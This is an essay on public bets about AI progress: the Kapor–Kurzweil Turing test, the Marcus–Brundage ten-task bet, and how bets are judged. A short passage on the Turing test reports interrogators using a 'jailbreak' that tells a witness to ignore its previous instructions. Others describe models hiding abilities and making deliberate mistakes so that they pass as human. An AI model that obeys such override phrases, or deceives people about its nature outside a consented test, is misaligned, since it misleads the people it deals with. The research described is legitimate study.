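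The researchers gave some models a minimal prompt, which told them they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator they were human. It also supplied recent news and information that participants would have in common, such as course schedules or pay. A longer prompt added a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine.

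The win rate is the share of rounds in which the interrogator picked the AI as the human, so 50% means interrogators did no better than guessing.

| System and prompt | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
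| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both five-minute experiments, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 73% of its rounds, significantly more often than they chose the real person. With the minimal prompt, they chose it in 36%. The 15-minute experiment used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. It involved 205 online workers, and the median conversation grew to 22 messages.

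#### Why the experiments don't settle the bet

No committee organised these experiments under the 2002 rules, so their results can't decide the bet. The preprint cites the Kapor–Kurzweil rules as a different version of the test. The practical differences matter more for predicting how a real session would go.

The bet allows two hours for each interview, eight times as long as the 15-minute experiment. At the same pace, an interview would contain about 176 messages, and probably more, since the judge would handle one conversation instead of two. LLaMa's results suggest that more time helps interrogators. With the same persona and recruitment platform, its win rate fell from 65% in five minutes to 56% in fifteen. ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is large enough to rule out chance, and 56% is still no worse than a person's result. Jones and Bergen suggest testing for an hour or more.

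The researchers did not choose interrogators for their skill, so experts might do better. But interrogators who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently more accurate. Interrogators were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions. The committee could appoint judges who know these methods, which the rules don't forbid.

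The students may have done better than the online workers because they could ask each other about campus slang and lunch spots. Judges and foils from the same background could use this advantage in the bet even if they didn't know one another.

Scoring also differs, because a judge in the bet compares the computer with three people. If GPT-5 kept its 59% rate against each human foil over two hours, its chance of passing a trial would be a little above the 56% chance that a perfect imitation would have, so it could easily fail.

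The experiments count most heavily against Kapor's reasoning. He expected a machine to give itself away when a judge asked about human experience, but such questions were among the least effective at exposing machines. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because their training data contains so many. People have evidently written down enough of what Kapor called tacit knowledge for a model to convince a stranger for a few minutes. No one has yet tested his claim about a determined judge with two hours.

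### Must a capable machine hide its abilities?

A modern AI can give itself away by answering too fast, writing too well or knowing too much. According to Wink, Kurzweil says in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, that AI now has to play dumb to pass. The San Diego results support this. The persona prompt denied the model any "expansive world knowledge", and interrogators were especially accurate when they judged a witness to be human for not knowing something. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

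If so, a machine could fail Kurzweil's test even though it exceeds people at everything the test was meant to detect. The second ground for amendment seems to offer a remedy, because failing a machine for knowing too much conflicts with the aim of finding human-level intelligence. The bettors could tell judges to disregard speed and breadth of knowledge.

Turing's 1950 paper gives little support for this change. It includes a sample exchange in which the witness takes about thirty seconds to add two numbers and gets the answer wrong. Turing also considered the objection that arithmetic would expose a machine, and answered that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes. He regarded pretence as part of the test, and Kapor and Kurzweil accepted it too when they allowed the computer to invent a human past. Kurzweil acknowledged in his essay that this made the computer's task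 harder than that of the human foils. Kapor can also veto the change, and he has no reason to help his opponent.

The burden also looks small in practice, because a single prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Pretending to be human for two hours would be harder, but Kurzweil wanted the test to measure consistency over a long conversation.

The more serious worry is that a machine could pass on style alone. Jones and Bergen reply that it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets, which superficial tricks can't achieve. Their evidence doesn't fully support this reply, because only the models had instructions to play a slangy introvert, and they concede that people might have done equally well with the same coaching. The committee could test this by giving the foils and the computer the same instructions. If a machine passed the bet's test but lacked ordinary human understanding,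 Kurzweil would win the bet but would be wrong that no trick could pass.

### Where the bet stands

Kurzweil still expects to win. Wink reports that in the 2024 book Kurzweil considers the Turing test "as we once knew it" passed, while his bet on a more rigorous version remains open. In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported that he was standing by 2029 and thought the date might be conservative. Kapor doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the bet since 2024. In April 2026, the bet's entry on Long Bets listed no result and no past or planned session.

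Forecasters favoured Kurzweil, but by very different margins. In October 2025, 525 people on Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's test before 2030, in answer to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. On Manifold, where traders use play money, Kurzweil's chance stood at 60% in one market in July 2025, and two other markets on the bet stood at 52% and 55% that November, as listed beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

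At even odds, any of these figures would make Kurzweil's side the better one to take. But 85% looks high compared with another Metaculus forecast from the same date, which put the median date for passing a long, informed and adversarial Turing test at May 2029. Forecasters also have to consider whether the test will be held in time, since Kapor wins unless a computer has actually passed by the end of 2029. Before then, someone must appoint the committee, write the missing rules, find the judges and pay for the interviews.

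## Betting on a list of tasks: Marcus and Brundage on AI by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published a bet on ten tasks. Unlike Kapor and Kurzweil, who wrote a long procedure for a single test, they left nearly all of the procedure to a panel of judges. Brundage had left OpenAI that October after six years, most recently as an adviser on readiness for AGI, and he expected very rapid progress. Marcus thought that AI companies were promising far too much.

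*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms of Marcus and Brundage's bet. If AI systems can perform at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they can perform fewer than eight, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

### How they chose the tasks

The tasks came from two lists Marcus had written in answer to Elon Musk. The first list held the five tasks from his $100,000 offer. *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (Marcus, 2022) lists them in order, from the easiest for most people to those that need a high degree of expertise. The text of the bet dates this list to 2023, but the letter appeared on 31 May 2022. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do the three tasks needed to win.

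Marcus wrote the second list after Musk's 2024 prediction of AI smarter than any one human. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, he named fourteen things he doubted AI could do by the end of 2025. Eleven were things ordinary people do, such as babysitting in an unfamiliar home or learning a new video game. The other three were writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and making a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery, feats he said some of the most skilled people manage "at least occasionally".

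These lists had different purposes. In 2022 Marcus wanted to know whether AI had become general, and three ordinary or expert tasks were enough. In 2024 he wanted to refute a claim that AI would outdo every human, which required only one piece of intellectual work that the best people could do and AI could not. Prize-level tasks are good counterexamples to such a claim, but they are odd items in a test of general intelligence because hardly anyone can do them.

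Marcus and Brundage removed every task that involves physical action, because they didn't want the result to depend on advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. This took out seven of the eleven ordinary tasks in the 2024 list, so the prize-level tasks went from three in fourteen to three in ten. They also required those three tasks to be done "with little or no human involvement", a condition the earlier list lacked.

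| | Task | Earlier list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarise it accurately without spoilers and explain the characters | 2022 and 2024 |
| 2 | Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | 2022 |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) | 2024 |
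| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | 2024 |
| 5 | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | 2024 |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a non-expert | 2022 |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | 2024 |
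| 8 | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, with little or no human involvement | 2024 |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement | 2024 |
| 10 | Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can verify | 2022 |

Marcus and Brundage described four of the ten tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The order of the list fits this grouping. Both men agreed that success at eight of the tasks would be "strong evidence" that AI had become general.

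A list of varied tasks can reveal weaknesses that a single exam would miss. In November 2026, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raised the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. A bet that also includes films, obituaries and legal briefs has a better chance of detecting such a weakness than a bet on a mathematics contest alone.

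### The odds and the donations

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so his implied probability that AI will succeed is 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%. Marcus needs to believe only that AI has more than a 9% chance of falling short, so he could have taken the bet even if he expected to lose.

Marcus and Brundage later added a note saying that the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence and did not indicate any lack of confidence on Marcus's part. This is correct, because even a sceptic who was certain of winning would have good reason to accept ten-to-one odds if an opponent offered them.

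Others thought Brundage had offered far too much. In early January 2025, 54 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, a fair stake for him against Marcus's $2,000 would have been about $410.

Both men also pledged to donate their own sum regardless of who wins, so charities will receive $22,000, and the winner decides where all of it goes. If Brundage wins, he still gives away $20,000, but to a charity he chooses.

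The pledge doesn't change the odds, but it can soften the loss. Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar does twice as much good at his charity as at Marcus's, and that without the bet each man would have given the same sum to his own choice. If Brundage won, Marcus's $2,000 would move to the better charity, a gain Brundage would value at $1,000. If he lost, his own $20,000 would move to the worse one, a loss he would value at $10,000. The ratio is still ten to one, but both amounts are half as large. If he valued the two charities equally, losing the bet would not reduce the good he thought his money did. Marcus and Brundage said they wanted to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions, not to make money, and the pledge suits that aim. It also makes ten-to-one odds a weaker sign of confidence than they would be if Brundage stood to save $20,000 by being right.

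### What eight out of ten requires

Three of the tasks require prize-level work: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction; writing Oscar-caliber screenplays; and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. Brundage needs AI to do at least one of these, because he would lose even if it did all seven of the other tasks. If it fails one of those seven, he needs two of the three, and if it fails two, he needs all three.

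Let P₇, P₆ and P₅ be the chances that AI does exactly seven, six or five of the other tasks. Brundage's chance of winning is

P₇ × P(at least one of the three) + P₆ × P(at least two) + P₅ × P(all three)

Suppose AI has a 90% chance on each of the seven and a 30% chance on each prize-level task, and that the results are independent. This gives

0.48 × 0.66 + 0.37 × 0.22 + 0.12 × 0.03 ≈ 40%

These assumptions are generous to AI, yet they leave Brundage far below the 91% he needs. Even with a 98% chance on each of the seven, he would need a chance of about 63% on each prize-level task to break even. The real chances are not independent, because a system that could write a great novel could probably also write a great screenplay. Even so, Brundage's odds make sense only for someone who expects AI to match the most admired human work within three years.

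Brundage did expect something like that. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he forecast during 2025, "very roughly", "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027". But an AI could be superhuman in most respects without writing a book that deserves a Pulitzer. Neither man published a probability alongside the odds, so nobody can tell whether Brundage put his chance above 91% or accepted unfavorable odds to make his forecast public.

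### What counts as doing a task

#### Systems that exist and tasks that are feasible

The bet is about whether AI systems "exist" that can perform the tasks. Marcus and Brundage explain that they mean whether the tasks are "technically feasible" at modest cost. An AI shouldn't fail a task just because nobody has applied a system to it, for instance because the task has no commercial value.

This explanation helps Brundage, but it means the judges must decide what an AI could have done if someone had set it to work. They can test the cheaper tasks directly, for example by giving a system a new novel and asking it questions. The more expensive tasks are harder to check. The suggested limit for each task is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, so a full trial of all ten could take $10 million and nearly two years of one person's work. That is out of proportion to a bet with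 $22,000 at stake, and nobody has promised to pay for it. The judges would probably have to rely on what companies and researchers had published.

Feasibility is hardest to apply to the scientific task because judges can't establish that an AI could have made a discovery unless it has made one.

The judges may take months to decide, but the terms do not say whether they can test a 2027 system in 2028. The system may no longer be available by then, because companies withdraw old models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. The bettors could keep testing possible by asking a company to keep one system available to the judges.

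#### The budget and human involvement

Ten person-weeks is about 400 hours, yet the three prize-level tasks allow only "little or no human involvement". A person who spent 400 hours commenting on drafts of a novel would be deeply involved in writing it. The two conditions are compatible if people spend the hours on preparation, such as building the software around a model, and stop helping once the writing begins. That is a sensible reading, but Marcus and Brundage did not state it.

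A subtler problem is that a person could help the AI by choosing among its drafts. With $1 million of computing, an AI could write thousands of complete novels. A person who read a hundred of them and submitted the best would have done much of an editor's job without changing a word. The terms would need to require the AI to choose its own final version, much as Christiano required one final proof for each Olympiad problem.

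It is also unclear whether the budget covers learning to do a task or doing it once. A million dollars is an absurd price for a single legal brief but a modest budget for developing an AI that can write them.

#### How general the AI has to be

Marcus and Brundage ruled out using ten completely separate systems but allowed some tailoring to each task. They compared this to people, who also don't write Oscar-caliber screenplays without having seen a film. The tailoring must have a reasonable cost and must not amount to building a system entirely for one task.

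Most real products fall between a single general system and ten separate ones. A company might use one language model for everything but give it a different harness for games, law and mathematics. Or it might sell two models, one trained for writing and one for science. Both arrangements avoid ten separate systems, but the second is weaker evidence of general intelligence. The judges may rule on how general the successful systems are, but the terms don't specify how that should affect the count.

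The bet refers to "AI systems", but Marcus later used a stricter standard when he forecast how many of the tasks a "single system" could do in 2025. If one system can do five of the tasks and another can do a different three, Brundage could claim eight, and Marcus could answer that neither system can do more than five.

#### "Caliber", "reliably" and "bug-free"

Pulitzer-winning books don't define "Pulitzer-caliber," because a jury picks each winner from a single year's books and critics often disagree with the choice. The Oscars are even less help, because the Academy gives its screenplay awards only to released films, so an unproduced script can't qualify. Nobel committees often wait years to see whether a discovery holds up, while the judges of this bet have perhaps a few months.

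One reader of Marcus and Brundage proposed a test for the books and screenplays. Judges would read unfamiliar works, some by AI and some by award-winning humans, and try to tell which were which. An AI would pass if the judges grouped its work with the award winners'. This would keep prejudice against machines out of the verdict, but it would test imitation as well as quality. A brilliant book with a recognisable AI style would fail, so it would be better for the judges to rate the works for quality without being asked who wrote them.

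Only two of the ten tasks, those about novels and code, include the word "reliably." Another reader worried that AI could pass the others by a fluke, such as by writing one legal brief that happened to contain no invented cases. The terms don't specify how many briefs the judges must read, so a model that invents a case in one brief out of fifty would pass or fail depending on how many they read.

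Testing cannot confirm that a program meets the "bug-free" standard, because it can find bugs but cannot prove that none remain. A program's length is also a poor measure of how hard it is to write. A third reader pointed out that an operating system kernel is much harder to write than a copy of a blogging website, and that 10,000 lines of Prolog can express hundreds of times as much logic as 10,000 lines of COBOL. That reader could not think of a way to specify the difficulty without being too specific about the program.

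Giving the judges broad discretion is a reasonable answer to some of these problems. A reader described a group of people who had seen the same film five or six times and still couldn't agree on how much sympathy one character was meant to have for the Nazis. Marcus replied that he didn't expect machines to be "magic" and would accept an answer that set out the considerations on each side. But discretion works only if the judges know which questions are open. In a discussion of whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife, one person called the question undecided, while another thought the film made the answer so clear that an AI that missed it could not be AGI.

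### The missing judges and the amendments

A panel of judges will have to settle all of this. Marcus and Brundage did not name the judges when they announced the bet, and agreed only to choose them together. The published terms still listed no judges in late June 2026, almost eighteen months later. Marcus has told a reader that he is not a judge.

The delay in choosing judges makes it easier for either man to block a result. Unlike Kapor and Kurzweil, Marcus and Brundage have no outside body to appoint a judge if they can't agree, so either can reject every candidate. In 2024 neither knew which judges would favour him, but as 2027 goes on both will be able to guess how a given judge would rule, which will make it harder for them to agree. Brundage has reason to take this seriously, since his StarCraft bet with Nintil ended as "Unclear" because of a condition that nobody had written down.

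Marcus and Brundage have amended two of the tasks. The obituary task asked for writing "without obvious hallucinations that aren't grounded in reliable sources", which confused a reader because it seems to allow hallucinations that are grounded in reliable sources. An amendment now requires biographies and obituaries of the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*, but it leaves the confusing phrase in place.

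The other amendment concerns mathematical proofs. Marcus's collaborator Ernest Davis wrote the original version, which covered "arbitrary" proofs, and the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about its structure. A published proof usually relies on results from other papers, which rely on still others, and a computer can't check the proof until someone has converted all of those results into a form it can read. An AI could therefore understand a ten-page proof completely and still have to convert hundreds of pages of other people's work.

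After Litt and Davis discussed the task, the bettors limited it to proofs that cite only theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics. A paper also qualifies if the AI can trace its citations back to such a library by reading no more than N additional pages. The AI must correctly convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, and the judges make the final decision.

Marcus and Brundage presented this as softening the task as well as clarifying it. It does remove the endless chain of earlier results, but a single failure in 20 papers still fails the whole task. They also left N as "TBA" (to be announced), and it was still blank in June 2026. An N of 5 would admit only nearly self-contained papers, while an N of 500 would bring back the original difficulty. The choice of library matters too, because more papers become eligible as mathematicians add to these collections.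 Specifying a version dated to the end of 2027 would solve that problem.

A third source of confusion about the announcement was a prediction market on Manifold that opened with terms from an earlier stage of the negotiation. A commenter pointed out that the published version was final, and the creator began updating the market. Bettors should date each amendment and keep the old wording visible, so that people who trade on a bet or quote a price for it know which version they are using.

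### Whether Brundage let Marcus off too easily

Tamay Besiroglu, who had lost a bet against rapid progress, complained that Brundage had let Marcus off too easily. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, agreed in his links for January 2025, archived on the page *Miles Brundage*. He thought Marcus's public statements amounted to saying that modern AI is mostly hype and does nothing like thinking. But the bet is on whether AI will do Nobel-caliber science by the end of 2027, so someone could think that AI reasons well and will transform the economy, and still expect Marcus to win.

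Alexander did not blame Marcus for taking the best terms he could get. But he worried that if AI made a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 and did not quite write a Pulitzer-quality book, Marcus would claim victory over AI optimists in general. Alexander guessed that most people would place such progress at about the 95th percentile for speed.

His example needs correcting, because a Nobel-caliber discovery plus the seven other tasks makes eight, and Brundage would win without the book. Marcus would win only if AI also failed at least one of those seven. That could easily happen, given standards such as "bug-free" code and 20 proofs out of 20. Alexander's worry would then apply, since Brundage could lose over a software bug even if AI had made a historic discovery.

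The best reply is that Brundage was testing his own forecast. He and Marcus call the bet "a trackable test of his previously stated views". Someone who predicts AI that is superhuman in most respects within three years should be willing to bet on very hard tasks. Easier tasks would have tested a weaker claim.

If Marcus won, he could fairly say that Brundage had been far too confident, but he would have almost no new evidence against optimists who never expected prize-winning work by 2027. Suppose, for illustration, that Brundage gives AI a 95% chance of doing eight tasks, Marcus gives it 5%, and a more moderate optimist gives it 15%. If AI falls short, the likelihood ratio favours Marcus over Brundage by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19 to 1, but over the moderate optimist by only 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.1 to 1.

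Marcus had also offered an easier target in his 2022 letter, where he invited Musk "or anyone else" to beat three of five tasks in 2029. In January 2025 Metaculus listed a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030, while its forecasters expected Marcus to beat Brundage. The later deadline explains some of the difference, as do the tasks and the threshold. An optimist who wants to test Marcus's general scepticism could offer him a bet on the seven tasks that don't require prize-level work.

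Besiroglu and Alexander are therefore right that the bet is a poor test of whether modern AI is mostly hype. Marcus would win whether AI completed seven of the tasks or only one, even though completing seven would show much greater capability. The judges could make the bet more informative by ruling on every task and publishing the total.

There is also a risk that Marcus will discount a defeat. In February 2026 Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus objected, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, to treating performance on individual, often well-known tasks as proof of general intelligence. Marcus can hold this view and, without contradiction, still accept ten varied tasks as strong evidence. He and Brundage agreed in advance on what eight successes would show, so readers can hold him to that if he repeats the objection after the result.

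### The evidence so far

Marcus made an early forecast about the list in *25 Predictions for 2025*, where he predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He would not have been shocked if AI had reliably solved none. A reviewer graded this forecast "Correct" in *2025 in AI predictions*, and thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading task, but not any four. The grade was based on one person's judgement, not on a trial of the ten tasks, and the forecast would have held even if a system had solved four. The same reviewer graded as "likely false" a forecast by Brundage that AI capable of causing a very serious incident would arrive in 2025.

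AI has advanced a great deal since then, though much of the evidence does not match the wording of the bet.

#### Films, novels and factual writing (tasks 1, 2, 3 and 5)

The novel task looks the closest to done of these four, given the verdict on 2025. Judges could easily settle it with a few books published after the system's training, so that it couldn't rely on memorised plot summaries and reviews. The film task is less certain. In January 2025 a reader reported that OpenAI's o1 model had given the wrong answer about the murder in *No Country for Old Men*, but one question to a model that is now two years old is weak evidence about today's systems. The film was also old and much discussed, while the bet requires a new one.

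The obituary and legal brief tasks depend mainly on whether AI still makes things up. In May 2026 the newsletter Today in Tabs described a new book on AI and truth as full of quotations that AI had invented. The case shows that the problem still reached print in 2026, but not what the best system could do with access to sources and a budget for checking every sentence, which the bet allows. That November, Marcus still maintained that AI wasn't trustworthy enough for many applications, so he is likely to press the judges on these tasks.

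#### Video games (task 4)

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant because that benchmark also uses unfamiliar environments. But those environments are small, and the bet covers "almost any" new video game, including long ones with fast action and elaborate stories. Even some sceptics expect AI to pass. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that language models will be widely seen as reaching a plateau, but also that by the end of 2027 AI will beat a wide variety of games it has never played.

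#### Code (task 6)

AI can now build large programs with little human time. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reported on software that Eli Tyre had built in two months with a Claude subscription and 70 hours at the screen. By one estimate, the same work would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours and cost $500,000. That estimate came from Anthropic's Fable model, so it is an AI's assessment of work done largely by AI, and it doesn't account for bugs.

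The task's length requirement is no longer much of an obstacle. The judges still have to decide how many hidden bugs they will tolerate, and whether a program that uses ordinary libraries breaks the rule against gluing existing code together. If they allow no bugs, AI could fail while writing better code than any human team. A fixed set of acceptance tests, written by people who haven't seen the program, would give both sides a usable standard.

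#### Proofs (task 10)

This task has the strongest evidence in its favour of any of the harder ones. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, produced with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it passed several checkers, according to Understanding AI.

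The bet instead requires an AI to convert 20 existing papers from different areas. An AI that can formalise a new argument of that size probably has most of the necessary ability, but nobody can run the official test until the bettors fill in N. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. People will also have to check that this statement matches the theorem in the paper.

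#### Discoveries (task 9)

The same proof is a good test case for the criteria "paradigm-shifting" and "little or no human involvement". Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work, but says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but stressed that it had needed extensive human guidance. He added that, as far as he had heard, the proof had not yet introduced any new techniques or concepts. He did not mention the bet, but he would need these objections to argue that the proof does not meet the two criteria.

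The timeline in Alpöge's letter runs from 6 October to 16 November, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. One person working for those six weeks would be well within the bet's budget of ten person-weeks, although Marcus speaks of a collaboration over months. The project could therefore meet the budget and still involve too much human help.

Whether it counts as a Nobel-caliber discovery is just as open. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the task asks for scientific discoveries. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight and understanding, and that the AI proofs have not. Judges who agreed would want an explanation that scientists could use, while others might consider only the importance of the solved problem.

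#### Books and screenplays (tasks 7 and 8)

If the judges reject every scientific result, Brundage's chances depend on AI's writing, and opinions of that differ. In his November newsletter, Mowshowitz described AI as "remarkably bad" at writing, while the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, whom he quotes, called Google's Gemini Neon great at it. In a small experiment, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure Golden Age detective novel and asked them to predict what came next. They wrote better when asked to predict than when asked to write, and Astra did best by far, but Piper still found it very hard to get good prose out of any of them.

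Scenes are also much shorter than books. *hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year review of forecasts, considers whether AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as the admired game *Counterfeit Monkey*. Two AI models the reviewer consulted agreed that it "pretty clearly" could not yet. The standard depends on one person's taste in games, but it is closer than Piper's scenes to what the bet requires, a long and original work made with almost no human help.

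A dispute in May 2026 showed how hard it will be to judge literary quality. Critics alleged that AI had written "The Serpent in the Grove", which had won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The magazine *Granta*, which published the story, said it had shown the text to Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated. Today in Tabs mocked the magazine for this and called the story bad, but acknowledged that AI authorship was only alleged.

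Even if the allegation is true, the work would not count as the book Brundage needs, because it is a short story, its award was regional, and outsiders don't know how much a person contributed. But it would mean that AI prose had impressed literary prize judges who thought a person wrote it. If the allegation is false, readers condemned a human writer's prize-winning work because they believed a machine had produced it. In both cases, suspicion about the author affected how people judged the prose. A panel would face the same problem if it knew which books were by AI, so it should rate them blind, alongside recent prize winners that its members have not read.

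## Choosing who decides

Marcus and Brundage left the hardest questions about their bet to judges they have yet to choose. A good judge understands the subject and has nothing to gain from the result, but such people are hard to find in a specialised field. Bettors can appoint one of themselves, a neutral person, a panel or an outside institution, or they can let a poll decide.

### Parties, neutral people, panels and institutions

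A party who acts as judge costs nothing and already knows what the terms were meant to test. But self-interest can distort even an honest party's verdict. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who judges his own bet on AI, described how this happens in an interview with Epoch AI. He said that looking at the finished proof is often the best way to judge how hard a problem was, but by then it is tempting to say the problem wasn't so hard after all. Litt called this "a little dangerous" when the solver is an AI, because it leads people to move the goalposts.

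A neutral judge has no money at stake and can use common sense when a literal reading of the terms would be unreasonable. Astral Codex Ten describes a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be prevented from fulfilling his duties, a condition that, read literally, might cover half an hour stuck in an elevator. At the prediction market Kalshi, a staff member decides such cases. Private bettors have to find someone who will do the same work for a fee or as a favour, and who will still be available years later. If that person makes a mistake, nobody else can correct it. In a dispute about AI, an expert judge may work for a company whose product is being judged.

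A panel reduces the effect of one person's mistakes. Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* describes a $1,000 bet between the market's creator and Geby Jaff, the founder of Archivara. Three judges agreed in advance will review the top 20 AI research papers of December 2026. For each paper they will vote on whether an AI agent did most of the research after receiving a single high-level goal. If each judge independently has an 80% chance of being right about a paper, the majority is right with a probability of

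3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ ≈ 90%

The gain from using three judges disappears if they all make the same mistake. That could easily happen here, because they may not be able to tell from a finished paper how much a person steered the work. Each judge also has to assess 20 papers, which is a lot of work for a $1,000 bet. If each side fills one seat, as on the Kapor–Kurzweil committee, the third member may decide every close case alone.

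An outside institution has a reputation to protect and usually doesn't know that the bet exists, but it follows its own timetable. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, a market with an end-of-2025 deadline, left the validity of any proof to the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. It considers paying only after a proof has been out in a qualifying publication for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Even a correct proof published on the last day of 2025 could not have won the prize until the end of 2027.

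Institutions may also answer a different question from the one people are betting on. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* requires the proof to be peer reviewed and published in a prestigious journal, but the outcome also depends on whether the proof came from people, an AI or both together. Referees can judge whether a proof is correct and important, but they have no reason to work out how much of it a machine did.

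Proof-checking software such as Lean checks proofs much faster than a journal does and has no stake in who wins, but people still have to check that the theorem is the right one. When David Budden claimed a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, another Millennium Problem, traders on Manifold's *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* discussed what to do if a proof both used an unsound assumption and stated the wrong problem. One pointed out that software finds a bad assumption automatically, and few people would then bother to examine the statement.

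### Litt's bet with Besiroglu

In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not be able to write top-level mathematics papers on its own by 2030. Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI, so he was no more neutral than Litt. Litt gave him odds of three to one, which imply a 25% chance that AI will succeed. The two agreed that Litt would decide the outcome.

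Litt and Besiroglu have each published a description of the terms. Litt's is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. Besiroglu's (2025) is in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, a prediction market on Manifold.

| | Litt's wording | Besiroglu's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "the best few papers published in 2025" | Papers published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025 |
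| Field | Not restricted | Number theory |
| Cost | Comparable to that of human experts | $100,000 per paper for running the AI |
| Human help | The AI works autonomously | No detailed guidance relevant to the mathematics |
| Deadline | "by 2030" | March 2030 |

The *Annals* is among the most selective journals in mathematics, but one trader estimated that it publishes around 40 papers a year, so "the best few" is probably the higher standard. An AI that produced work as good as a typical *Annals* paper could satisfy Besiroglu's wording but not Litt's. However, Besiroglu's wording is restricted to number theory, so an outstanding geometry paper would satisfy only Litt's.

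The two cost limits began as one idea. Litt explained in the market's comments that $100,000 was a rough estimate of the cost of having a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper. Besiroglu later clarified that inflation won't change the figure. At 3% annual inflation, $100,000 in 2030 will buy what about $86,000 bought in 2025, while the cost of a human expert will probably have risen.

Besiroglu also clarified that the AI has to do original research, not just produce a paper that passes for it. When a trader asked whether a single paper would be enough, Besiroglu posted ChatGPT's interpretation of his terms, and the trader asked why he didn't answer himself. Litt replied that he understood the bet to be about a capability, so the AI must be able to repeat its success. But he added that traders should expect a "Yes" if an AI autonomously proved the Riemann hypothesis before 2030.

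Another trader asked whether a few successes in thousands of attempts would count as repeatable, or whether the average cost of a successful paper had to stay within the budget. A third took it to mean the average cost, which is

cost of one attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

This is the better reading, because otherwise a company could spend a fortune on failures and report only the cost of the successes.

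Litt called the market an "imperfect proxy" for the question he and Besiroglu had been discussing, whether the best models would be better than top mathematicians at research. He didn't know how he would rule if AI wrote great papers in some parts of number theory but not others. In unclear cases, he intended to lean towards giving Besiroglu the win.

#### How Litt changed his mind

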